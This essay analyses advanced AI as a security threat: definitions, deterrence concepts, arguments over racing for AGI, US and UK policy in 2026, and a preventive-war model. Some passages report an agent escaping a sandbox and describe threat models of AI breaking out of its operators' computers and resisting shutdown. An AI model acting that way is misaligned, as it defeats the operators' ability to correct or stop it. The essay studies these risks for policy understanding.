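# Advanced AI as a threat to national and global security, and how that concern differs from worries about chatbots

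## Background: models, chatbots and what it means to destabilise security

Analysts, officials and campaigners ask whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) threatens national and international security. They worry that it could upset relations between states, put weapons of mass harm in more hands, or escape the control of the people who run it. In September 2026 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for the most capable systems (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). OpenAI also makes ChatGPT, but the familiar complaints about chatbots concern unsafe advice, emotional dependence and false statements. The two sets of worries are easy to confuse because the same AI is often behind both.

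### One model, several uses

A model is a trained AI system. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the program that uses them to turn an input into an output. A chatbot is a product in which a model converses with a user. An agent is a model that has tools and a goal and takes many steps on its own.

Suppose a pupil asks a chatbot why leaves are green. The company's software adds instructions and filters, passes the text to the model and displays the reply. The model then does nothing until the pupil types again. Now suppose an engineer takes the same model, with its weights unchanged, and gives it the source code of a hospital's records system, a way to run programs, and the goal of finding flaws that would let an outsider in. The model reads a file, generates a guess about a flaw, writes a small program to test it, runs the program and reads the result. It then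 moves on to the next guess, and continues like this for hours. The engineer can start a thousand copies, each on a different part of the code, if there are enough chips to run them.

The resulting list of flaws is as useful to attackers as to the people fixing the software, and both uses already occur. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. It also says that criminal groups and state-linked attackers use general-purpose AI in their operations, and that Google's agent Big Sleep reportedly foiled an attempt to exploit a flaw in 2025.

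The software around a model also changes what the model can do. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's newly released GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which an agent explores unfamiliar environments and has to work out the goal without instructions. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that kept its reasoning from one request to the next. Assessing what a model could do for a foreign intelligence service therefore requires knowing what software that service has built around it.

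### Narrow, general and superhuman AI

Narrow AI is designed for one kind of task, such as playing chess or recognising images. A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of cognitive tasks without being rebuilt for each one. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability reached so far, and an open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run.

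Models for biology are hard to classify as either narrow or general. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other biological molecules, as general-purpose because researchers can adapt it to various tasks. The report's glossary, however, describes biological tools as specialised models. The narrow label seems to suit AlphaFold 3 better for questions of security, because it cannot write software or plan a military operation.

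How general a system is and how capable it is are separate matters. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* gives the pocket calculator as an example of a superhuman but narrow system, and the first large language models (models trained on text) as examples of general but barely articulate ones. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, must be both general and capable. It is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, a definition close to the one in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in nearly every domain. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold at a system more capable than large organisations of humans, so the comparison is with a ministry or a research institute rather than a clever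 person.

Narrow AI and general-purpose AI exist in December 2026, but whether AGI exists is disputed. At the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" (Information Age, *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, went further and declared that AGI had arrived (Revell, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, 2026). OpenAI sells the model and Nvidia sells the chips behind it, and the AGI Society points out that neither man offered a definition or a test. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that there would surely be trivial things an eight-year-old can do that Astra cannot. The ARC Prize Foundation, whose benchmark Brockman had cited, called the model meaningful progress but declined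 to call it AGI.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as AGI. OpenAI's charter, which Information Age quotes, defines it as AI that works on its own and does better than people at most economically valuable work. Some researchers think the language models of 2023 were already general enough to qualify. On the stricter definition above, nobody has shown that AGI exists, and there is no agreed test that could show it.

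Superintelligence is a simpler case, because nobody says they have built it, and even people who think the AGI era has begun write about it as something still to come. Constantin reports that on 30 November 2026 Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that they proposed limits AI companies should agree on in advance.

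Whether a model counts as AGI may matter less for security than the argument over the label suggests. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, discusses "spiky" AI, which has extraordinary abilities in a few areas, such as cybersecurity, and ordinary ones elsewhere. A model that fails Walsh's test with the eight-year-old could still find flaws in a power grid's software faster than any team of humans.

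### Terms from the nuclear age

Most of the vocabulary for discussing AI and relations between states comes from the Cold War. Deterrence means dissuading an attack, usually by threatening punishment. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union attacked the other's homeland, in large part because each expected ruin in return. Such a threat works only if the victim can still carry it out, so both built a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a first strike. An attacker can target airfields and missile silos, but submarines on patrol are very hard to find. Three NATO countries and Russia still treat that difficulty as central to their deterrence, as Pruet and colleagues note.

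A security dilemma is a situation in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others less secure, so they respond in kind. In the 1960s the Soviet Union began to build missile defences around Moscow. American planners saw these defences as a threat to their ability to retaliate, and responded in part by putting several warheads on each missile. The Soviet Union then did the same. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the two sides agreed to leave themselves mostly undefended for the sake of strategic stability, a condition in which no nuclear-armed state gains by striking first or by rushing to arm.

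The balance between attack and defence is the advantage one has over the other in a given field. Nuclear missiles gave attack the advantage, because defending cities meant stopping nearly every warhead. The Cold War could still be fairly stable, because hidden submarines were hard to destroy and could retaliate against an attacker's cities. With AI, the balance probably differs from field to field. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves open whether attackers or defenders will gain more in cyberspace. It also cites a study suggesting that attack already has the advantage in biology and that AI may add to it.

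### Four meanings of "destabilise"

Writers who call AI destabilising may mean any of four things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

AI may make war between great powers more likely by changing the balance of power, or what governments believe about it. AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and tests of its abilities are often inaccurate, so Rendall and colleagues think that two rival governments could each conclude that they would win. Fear of a future shift in the balance can also be dangerous. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster. Ten years later, navies would face a century's worth of new science, and the last of the twelve planned US Columbia-class missile submarines would not yet have made its first deployment. This is an illustration, not a forecast, but it shows why a state might worry about its second-strike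 capability long before anyone had found a submarine. It might then consider preventive war, which means starting a war now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later.

AI may also make a crisis harder to manage, even if no government wants war and the balance of power has not changed. Automation shortens the time for decisions, which may lead governments to hand more of them to machines. The Soviet "dead hand", a system meant to secure retaliation even if a first strike had killed the leadership, is a precedent. Rendall and colleagues add that one side in a confrontation might not know that a hidden cyberattack had already compromised its forces. They acknowledge that AI could also help by monitoring arms control agreements or correcting the misperceptions and emotions that lead people into wars.

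Another concern is that a sect, a criminal gang or a single person could gain the means of mass harm. Threats of retaliation may do little to deter such actors. The risk depends on uplift, meaning how much AI help improves a person's performance at a harmful task compared with other sources of help. In 2025 several developers released new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices to develop biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. This does not show that a novice could succeed, and it is still hard to judge how far material obstacles hold novices back, according to the report. Open-weight models make the risk harder to control because developers cannot recall them after release and users can remove their safeguards more easily.

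Finally, states may lose authority, either at home or over their own machines. At home the cause could be a shock to employment, or a company that commands more of a vital resource than the government does. Pruet and colleagues think it plausible that private spending on advanced AI now exceeds the military research budget of nearly every country. (The experts they interviewed also feared the reverse, governments with too much authority, which use AI to watch their citizens and suppress dissent. That is a grave matter, though instability is an odd name for it.)

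The fear about AI systems themselves is loss of control, in which they act against their operators' wishes and nobody can stop or correct them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which draws on evidence published before December 2025, judged that the systems of the time lacked the abilities for this. Constantin reports that in September 2026 OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment for training. This was a small failure of the same kind, but not a full loss of control, because the company noticed and could still act.

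A change that eases one of these dangers can worsen another. Pruet and colleagues use cost as an example. If the AI that matters for military power needs far more computing than anyone has yet bought, only the United States and perhaps China could build it. That would shut out small groups, but other nations would risk military irrelevance. If it turns out to be cheap, those nations could keep up, but small groups could build it too.

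### From military AI to general systems

Rendall and colleagues observe that for years, scholars of international relations wrote mostly about narrow AI in weapons and command systems. In 2018 Michael Horowitz considered whether states might let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. That same year, Kenneth Payne argued that a technology based on recognising patterns is poorly suited to tasks that require empathy and an understanding of context. Payne gave the example of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, in which a machine programmed to expect rational opponents might have made mistakes that American and Soviet officials avoided. James Johnson's book *AI and the Bomb* continued this line of work in 2023.

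That focus suited the technology of the time. The best-known AI system of the previous few years was AlphaGo, which in 2016 played the board game Go at a superhuman level but could do nothing else. Large language models then shifted the field from single-task systems to general ones, and the security debate shifted later.

Much of the push came from outside the universities. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay *Situational Awareness*, which raised the prospect that a small early lead in AI could grow into a decisive strategic advantage, large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others. Later that year the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The scenario *AI 2027* and the paper *Superintelligence Strategy* appeared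 in 2025. The paper called for a new security regime to prevent both domination by one state and loss of control of AI. The research organisation RAND also published a collection of essays on the AGI race that year.

By 2026 the discussion centred on general systems. Pruet and colleagues limited their study to frontier systems that can plan, reason and coordinate, leaving out image recognition and the last stage of targeting. In September Donald Trump, the US president, said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

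The attention has not brought agreement. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, told Pruet and colleagues that decision-makers hear both that AI will end the human race and that it cannot add four-digit numbers. Most people in the field now take one of five positions. Some analysts and officials want governments to treat advanced AI as a strategic capability, much as they treat nuclear technology. Others warn that a race to build it could itself start a war. A third group thinks superintelligence would endanger every state, including the one that built it. Sceptics of all three views expect AI to change security gradually, in ways that governments and armed forces can manage. Finally, some critics think the harms people already suffer from consumer chatbots should come first.

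## The case for treating advanced AI as a strategic capability

Supporters of this position argue that advanced AI will affect which countries can deter an attack, sustain a war or keep a secret. A new phone or search engine, by contrast, makes some companies richer and leaves relations between states much as they were. Supporters therefore think a government that treats advanced AI as one more product is neglecting its defence.

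### Lessons from earlier technologies

General advances in technology and slow shifts in economic strength have often changed the balance of power more than particular weapons have, Pruet and colleagues argue. One of their examples is the marine chronometer, a clock that keeps accurate time on a moving ship. The Earth turns fifteen degrees an hour, so a navigator who knows what time it is in London when the sun is at its highest over the ship can work out how far east or west the ship has sailed. A clock that was four minutes wrong could put the ship sixty nautical miles out of position. The chronometer was a tool for commerce, but it also brought European navies to coasts that had been safe from them. Steamships and quinine, a drug against malaria, later extended the reach of European armies, and the telegraph allowed commanders to direct distant forces almost at once. (Pruet and colleagues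 also mention the stirrup, which is a weaker example, because historians have argued for decades about whether it changed medieval warfare at all.)

A government that watched only its rivals' guns would have missed all of this. AI could have a similar effect because it does cognitive work, which makes up much of what a state does. Pruet and colleagues list scientific research, planning, forecasting, awareness of what rivals are doing and the efficient use of resources as examples.

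The atomic bomb is the obvious exception to the historical claim, since it was a single weapon that changed the balance of power within a few years. This history is also in some tension with the wish to treat AI as governments treat nuclear technology. A state can restrict access to plutonium with little harm to the rest of its economy, but it could not have restricted the steam engine in the same way. The history is therefore better evidence that AI will matter for national power than it is for any particular way of controlling AI.

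### Three pathways from AI to national power

Pruet and colleagues wrote their paper for OpenAI, which published it in February 2026 and benefits if governments regard its products as vital. The paper draws on interviews with eighteen people, including a former US national security adviser, a former navy secretary, several leaders of the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, and OpenAI's own chief economist. All eighteen had made their careers in American institutions, so the paper is a good guide to the US government's concerns but not to the Chinese government's. It is more cautious than one might expect given OpenAI's commercial interest. It makes no forecasts, and none of the people interviewed felt able to predict the outcome.

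New weapons and defences come from scientific research, and the United States has long funded more military research than its allies. In 2016 it spent about $78 billion on defence research and development, over seven times as much as all the other members of the OECD combined. The OECD is a group of mostly rich democracies that does not include China or Russia. If AI can do a large share of the research, spending on human scientists may no longer bring the same advantage. Neil Thompson, an economist of technology at MIT, told Pruet and colleagues that innovations might start appearing in new places around the world, and that this could change the balance of power if it happened fast.

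AI could help discover better radar-absorbing coatings, which would make aircraft harder to detect, and denser batteries, which would keep cheap drones in the air for longer. New sensors might find submarines. A breakthrough in codebreaking could let one side read the other's orders or send false ones. Codebreaking has since become a more immediate worry. In the first week of December 2026, the US National Security Agency and the AI industry warned that AI could undermine the digital defences of banks, governments and infrastructure, according to the Associated Press' *British spy chief warns of AI's 'catastrophic risks' and cyber disruption ahead* (2026).

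How much AI speeds up science matters because armed forces plan decades ahead on the assumption that science will advance at its usual pace. When Pruet and colleagues wrote, experts disagreed widely. Microsoft's chief executive wanted to fit the next 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials into 25. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan warned that AI might slow science down by getting good predictions out of bad theories, which would keep those theories in use. Pruet and colleagues thought the case for acceleration was getting stronger by the day but that there were still few measurements. They also argued that defence planners who assume little will change are not being cautious, even if they appear to be, which seems right whatever the measurements show.

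**Resources.** National power depends on materials, and technology can change which ones. Early in the twentieth century, Germany relied on imported saltpetre to make explosives. The Haber-Bosch process, which takes nitrogen from the air, reduced that dependence, and Pruet and colleagues say the process slowly unsettled alliances and the distribution of power. Companies and laboratories are now using AI to look for substitutes for rare earths, a group of metals that modern electronics need. AI also creates a dependence on computing power.

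Nobody knows whether a country with ten times its rival's computing would make discoveries at a decisively faster pace, but Pruet and colleagues give two reasons why it might. First, the abilities of frontier models have tended to improve together, so whoever is first to reach one threshold will probably be first to reach many. Second, some benefits of computing may come in jumps. In chess, for example, taking a pawn might look good for four moves and lose the game on the fifth. A player who can see three or four moves ahead takes the pawn, while a player who can see five leaves it alone and can set the same trap for others. Armies face similar choices when they reorganise their supply lines, because a new arrangement can look efficient until the enemy cuts the one railway it depends on. A small improvement in planning can therefore make a large difference if it lets the planner see far enough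 ahead to spot the trap. This argument is theoretical, and the advantage might be smaller in practice because war has no fixed rules and much of what a planner would need to know is hidden.

Computing power is useful only to people who know what to do with it. Pruet and colleagues roughly estimated that the United States had more than five million AI chips in early 2026, which could produce in a day several times the text of all the books ever written. But they did not think this output had yet changed the foundations of national power. They compared the situation to the early electrification of factories, when owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and left everything else as it was.

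Pruet and colleagues propose two measures that governments could use to count AI resources, as they already count missiles and warships. *National Inference Compute* would be the rate at which a country can keep producing tokens from models of a given quality. Tokens are the words and fragments of words that a language model reads and writes, and inference means running a model, as opposed to training it. *Compute Mobilization Latency* would be the time between a government's decision to use the country's computing capacity for a national purpose and that capacity becoming available.

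An imaginary case shows why a government would want both figures. Country A can produce 100 trillion tokens a day and country B only 20 trillion, at equal quality. A's chips are in commercial data centres serving paying customers, and its government needs 60 days to redirect them. B's government needs 5 days. By the time A's chips are available, B has been working on the crisis for 55 days and has produced 1,100 trillion tokens. A overtakes B's total on day 74, and after a year it has produced more than four times as much. B is therefore better off in a crisis that lasts a month, but much worse off in a long war.

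These measures would be crude, but a government that wants to treat AI as a strategic resource needs some idea of how much of it there is. A count of tokens is as poor a measure of the quality of a decision as the number of pages a general staff writes, and it is not obvious whether chips that an American company owns in another country should count as American.

**Understanding rivals.** Many wars have begun with one state misjudging another, and AI could change what states know. Pruet and colleagues are most interested in whether secrets will last as long as they used to. One of the two kinds they describe is social secrets, which are facts about people, such as what a cabinet said about its war plans. AI might infer these from public traces without a spy or leak. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told them that enemies could use patterns in military operations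 to find American forces.

Technological secrets are facts about the physical world or mathematics, so anyone clever enough can discover them independently. British intelligence invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate in code without first sharing a secret key, and kept it secret for years until outside researchers published the same idea. A capable AI could independently rediscover many secrets at once, including some about weapons. The United States protects certain information for fifty or seventy-five years and the designs of its weapons of mass destruction indefinitely, but guarding documents would not stop an AI from rediscovering what they contain.

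Governments might also find it harder to see what military capabilities their rivals are developing. A nuclear programme needs reactors or enrichment plants, which satellites can photograph, but a small data centre looks the same from outside whether or not the AI running in it has just made an important military discovery. It is hard to say whether these changes would make war more or less likely. Knowing more about a rival can calm unfounded fears, which is why arms control treaties include inspections, but a government that discovers a rival's weakness may be tempted to attack.

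### RAND's five problems

In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) asked a US Senate subcommittee in March 2025 what the government would do if a leading AI company announced a model that could supply, on demand, the equivalent of a million programmers as capable as the top 1% of human ones. The US military's main body of cyber operators, the Cyber Mission Force, has roughly 6,000 people. A private company would have a force more than 150 times as large, and the government might have only a few weeks to decide whether to use it, restrict it or protect the country against it.

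Jim Mitre is a vice-president of RAND but was speaking for himself. His testimony draws on a paper he and his colleague Joel Predd published a month earlier. OpenAI's interviewees included RAND's president, Jason Matheny, so the two accounts are not wholly independent. Mitre and Predd think AGI would create five problems for national security.

A *wonder weapon* is a sudden capability that gives a large advantage to whoever has it first. Mitre's example is a system so good at finding and exploiting flaws in an enemy's computers that its first attack would leave the enemy unable to strike back in cyberspace. The enemy might still have missiles, so the weapon would fall well short of removing a nuclear deterrent, but it could still upset the military balance in a region.

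A *systemic shift* is a broader change in what makes armed forces effective. If sensors improve faster than camouflage, large ships and columns of tanks become liabilities. If thousands of cheap drones can do the work of a few accurate missiles, countries with large factories gain the advantage. Inventing the technology first may matter little in such a shift. Mitre cites the political scientist Michael Horowitz, whose history of military innovation suggests that adopting a new technology well matters more. For instance, Britain built the first tanks, but Germany used tanks more effectively in 1940.

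AGI might also help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction by acting as what Mitre calls a "malicious mentor" that explains each step and puts it in context. Mitre notes that knowing how to build such a weapon is different from building it, but adds that AI agents may take over some of the practical tasks.

The problem of *artificial entities* is the least familiar to defence ministries. An AI system that could program well enough to break out of its operators' computers might act independently across the internet, with aims that nobody gave it. It might also resist being turned off, because it could not then achieve those aims. Such an adversary would have no territory or capital city, so the usual threats of retaliation would not deter it.

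Finally, the pursuit of AGI could cause *instability* before anyone has built it, because governments act on what they believe about their rivals' progress. If one government wrongly concludes that another is about to gain a decisive advantage, that mistake could be as dangerous as a real advantage.

Mitre gives no probabilities, but argues that AGI is plausible and that its effects would be serious enough to justify planning for it, even though it may never arrive. In the spoken testimony, Mitre asked the government to make sure its own people understand the technology, to give military operators enough computing power to experiment with it, and to prepare for contingencies such as a loss of control or a Chinese lead. A government could grant all of these modest requests without believing that AGI is near.

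### The argument for leading the race

Some people go further and conclude that their own country must be ahead. They reason that advanced AI will give its owner great power, that somebody will build it whatever any one country decides, and that it should be a country they trust. Pat Fitch, a deputy director of the Los Alamos National Laboratory, made an economic version of this argument to Pruet and colleagues. Fitch said that the most important thing is to get there first, and that the country that quietly used AI to put fusion power on the grid or build a $500 electric car "can own the economy of the world".

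Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) also argued that a lead could make AI development safer. A country with a comfortable lead could stop for some months if it found its systems behaving strangely, but would be tempted to carry on if a rival were only weeks behind. On this view, a lead is valuable even to someone whose main fear is loss of control, provided the leader uses the time for safety. Later that year, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a Manhattan-style programme that would give AI and data-centre companies long-term contracts and the highest defence priority for their supplies.

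The comparison with the Manhattan Project is less encouraging than the Commission perhaps intended. The United States began that project largely because it feared Germany would build the bomb first, but learned near the end of the war that Germany had not come close.

Mitre and Predd's list also gives only limited support for a race. The prospect of a wonder weapon is a good reason to want to be first, but a systemic shift is a reason to be good at adopting AI, which is a different skill. The former navy secretary Richard Danzig told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on assimilation, and compared an unprepared force to someone at a feast with their jaw wired shut. A country that leads can still lose control of its own systems, and terrorists can misuse its models as easily as anyone else's. Racing probably makes the instability worse, and some strategists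 expect that rivals would resort to sabotage before they let one state pull far ahead. One can therefore accept the case for treating AI as a strategic capability without accepting the weaker case for racing.

### US policy in late 2026

The US government has accepted both. Its website *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* describes the country as being "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". The stated reason is that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and security benefits. This reasoning is closer to Fitch's than to Aschenbrenner's, because it treats AI as an industry to dominate and does not depend on a single decisive breakthrough.

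Security concerns have since led the government to ask more of the companies. In June 2026 Trump signed the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order which says that advanced AI strengthens the nation but also raises new national security considerations. According to Scientific American, the order provides for companies to share new frontier models with the government for up to 30 days before wider release, and for "trusted partners" to have early access so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. This partly answers Mitre's question about the million programmers, because the people who defend power grids and banks would get access a few weeks before the wider release.

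Companies can decline to take part, however. Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* quotes a passage ruling out mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. Trump had called off a signing ceremony in May because of an earlier draft. According to Fortune (2026), he told reporters that the country was leading China and he did not want to get in the way of that lead.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence follows the same approach. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page document on 29 September. It calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding". In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) describes it as self-regulation in response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far.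 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it but said it was only "a start", while the presidential adviser David Sacks welcomed it as the companies "accepting responsibility". Vice-President JD Vance said that day that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

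On the same day, Trump ordered the federal government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the change as the start of a new era. The official US term now covers ordinary chatbots, so its use doesn't indicate whether a system is superintelligent in the usual sense.

A few days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force". Its leaders are the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). The director oversees the country's spy agencies, while the commission protects consumers and competition. The vice-president and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

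The US government thus describes AI as a strategic capability but still handles it largely as a commercial product. By contrast, Congress put atomic energy under a government commission in 1946, and the commission owned the country's fissile material and controlled who could learn how to use it. IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* (2026) reported in November on an analysis that found the government depends more and more on private firms to assess and control powerful AI. It relies on these companies because they have the expertise and most of the computing power, and because officials fear that strict rules would slow them down. But if the stakes are as high as the government says, it is taking a considerable risk by making the safeguards voluntary.

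### The view from British intelligence

Allied officials describe the danger in similar terms but draw a different conclusion. On 5 December 2026 Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, described to the Doha Forum in Qatar a world of "unpeace", in which hostile acts short of war are common and nobody has agreed how to respond to them. In the official text, Metreweli (2026), *Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 5 December 2026*, she warns that technological change is "accelerating the pace and scale of every threat". She said that the risks of misunderstanding and escalation are already growing, and that autonomous tools that have learned from a time of tension could bring "unprecedented danger".

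Her most specific remarks were about rogue actors. The Associated Press reported that MI6 is tracking "potentially catastrophic risks" of such actors using AI to develop chemical, biological or autonomous weapons, or to attack infrastructure and the cryptography that protects the world economy. She also called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems that then do the same, "imminent", and she wanted mechanisms to stop their capabilities from growing beyond human oversight. Three of Mitre and Predd's problems appear in the speech almost unchanged: weapons for non-experts, AI that escapes control, and instability.

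An intelligence chief may know things that outsiders do not, and Metreweli said her service was "with the labs". She gave her audience no evidence they could check, so the speech is better evidence of how seriously the British government takes these risks than of how large they are. Some of the concern stems from publicly known incidents. That week the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which had left some services offline for a week, was "AI-enabled". Al-Monitor's *UK spy chief urges collective action over AI 'peril'* (2026) also links the growing debate to several recent incidents, some in Britain.

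Metreweli called for international cooperation rather than asking Britain to win a race. "No nation can make this exponential tech safe alone," she said, because a model released in one place can pose a risk everywhere. She urged developers to open their laboratories to testing and to keep humans involved in all key decisions, and said that Britain would use its G20 presidency to seek a global agreement. Euronews' *UK spy chief warns of AI risks and calls for collective action* (2026) reports that she also said "we must talk" to China. Britain has little prospect of overtaking the United States or China in AI, so it has more to gain from common rules than either of them. The United States has also opened a dialogue with China, but as part of a strategy for staying ahead.

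## The view that a race for advanced AI could start a war

Some scholars accept that advanced AI could make a country very powerful, and conclude that racing for it is a mistake. In their view, a government that sees a rival about to obtain that power might race as well, but it might also sabotage the rival's work or go to war.

AI makes the security dilemma hard to escape. Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that the military and civilian uses of general-purpose AI are nearly indistinguishable. If the United States builds a very large data centre as protection against China, Chinese officials cannot tell from outside what its chips will be used for, so they have reason to plan for the worst and build more data centres of their own. American officials then reason the same way about the Chinese data centres.

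### Why racing might defeat its own purpose

Rendall and colleagues argue that a country racing for superintelligence runs three risks. It may lose the race, since at most one country can win and the United States is not guaranteed to be the winner. It may provoke a war. It may also lose control of what it builds, because developers who neglect safety will usually be faster. Earlier arms races carried the first two risks, but the risk of losing control is new and extends to countries that never joined the race.

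Katzke and Futerman reach a similar conclusion by granting the racers' own assumptions: that the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with their own survival. If both are true, a rival will see an American project as a threat to its existence and have a strong reason to stop it before it is complete. The rival might consider a limited strike on data centres and chip factories, with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, less dangerous than permanent subjection.

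They see only three ways to race without a serious risk of war. The rival might not have noticed that superintelligence matters, but then there is nobody to race against. The United States might keep its project secret, but the project's energy use, supply chains and researchers would be hard to hide, and even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. Or the rival might hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be close, and the leader would not have the spare months that Aschenbrenner wanted to spend on safety. Security good enough to stop China from stealing the results would protect the American lead, but it would also give China more reason to attack.

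The same assumptions imply two further dangers. An AI system that could outclass every army and every other AI system would probably have improved extremely fast, leaving its developers little time to work out how to control it. The few people in charge of it would also have the same advantage over their own country as over foreign ones. This would make a coup much easier, even though supporters usually justify such a project as a defence of democracy.

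This argument is effective against people who expect superintelligence to be decisive, such as Aschenbrenner, but weaker against the current US strategy, which mostly treats AI as an industry to dominate. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that a country can seek a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence. But a rival may not be able to tell these goals apart, especially when the American president says that whoever wins AI wins.

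Rendall and colleagues also doubt that a lead would be as useful as Aschenbrenner hoped. He wanted the United States to get ahead and then oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength. This would work only if China did not attack while the United States finished its superintelligence, and if the United States could then intimidate China into accepting its terms or disarm it without unacceptable losses. The United States would also have to care enough about safety to use its lead that way, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration does.

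### Is China racing?

Whether the United States would be joining a race or starting one depends on whether China is already racing. Rendall and colleagues do not see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. In public, at least, China neither talks nor acts as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which Rendall and colleagues compare to earlier interest groups that had privileged information and exaggerated foreign threats. The United States has not consistently acted as if it were racing either. It has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips, for example by allowing Nvidia to sell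 its H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

Two analysts who disagree about much else describe Chinese opinion similarly. Michael Mazarr of RAND writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that, according to most reports, Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and think that using AI matters as much as having the best model. Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence seems more common among influential people in China than in the United States.

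This is reasonable evidence against the claim that both countries are already racing to superintelligence. It cannot rule out a secret programme, and opinion may be changing. Rendall and colleagues cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. They also warn that the American account could become self-fulfilling, because China may feel forced to race if it comes to believe that the United States is racing.

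Taiwan makes a race more dangerous because a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from factories on the island, which China claims as its territory. China and the United States already had reasons to fight over Taiwan before AI chips became important, but Rendall and colleagues think a race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war. A blockade that stopped the supply of chips would slow American AI without an attack on American soil, and the more those chips mattered to the United States, the harder staying out would be. Delaney adds that once the two countries were fighting over Taiwan, attacks on data centres in the United States would seem less outlandish.

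### Preventive war as a commitment problem

Governments have considered preventive war before. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) note in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, and that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. Neither attack took place, but the reasoning for them is not obviously irrational.

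The political scientist James Fearon explained in the 1995 article "Rationalist explanations for war" why states may fight even when a bargain would be better for both. War destroys things that both sides value, so such a bargain should usually exist. One reason they may fail to reach it is a commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger can promise to be generous later, but it will have no reason to keep the promise once it is strong. Its rival knows this and may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

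A small example shows when this happens. Two states dispute something worth 1 a year to whoever holds it. Each values a benefit next year at 0.9 of the same benefit this year, so holding the good forever is worth V = 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. The declining state has a chance p₁ of winning a war now and p₂ of winning one next year, and fighting reduces its payoff by c.

If it attacks now, it can expect p₁V − c. If it waits, the most its rival can offer this year is the whole good, worth 1. From next year the rival will concede only what the declining state could win by fighting. That is worth p₂V − c, or nothing if the figure is negative. The declining state therefore attacks if

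p₁V − c > 1 + 0.9 × max(0, p₂V − c)

| Chance of winning now | Chance next year | Cost of war | Value of attacking | Value of waiting | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | Attack |
| 0.6 | 0.55 | 2 | 4 | 4.15 | Wait |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 7 | −1 | 1 | Wait |

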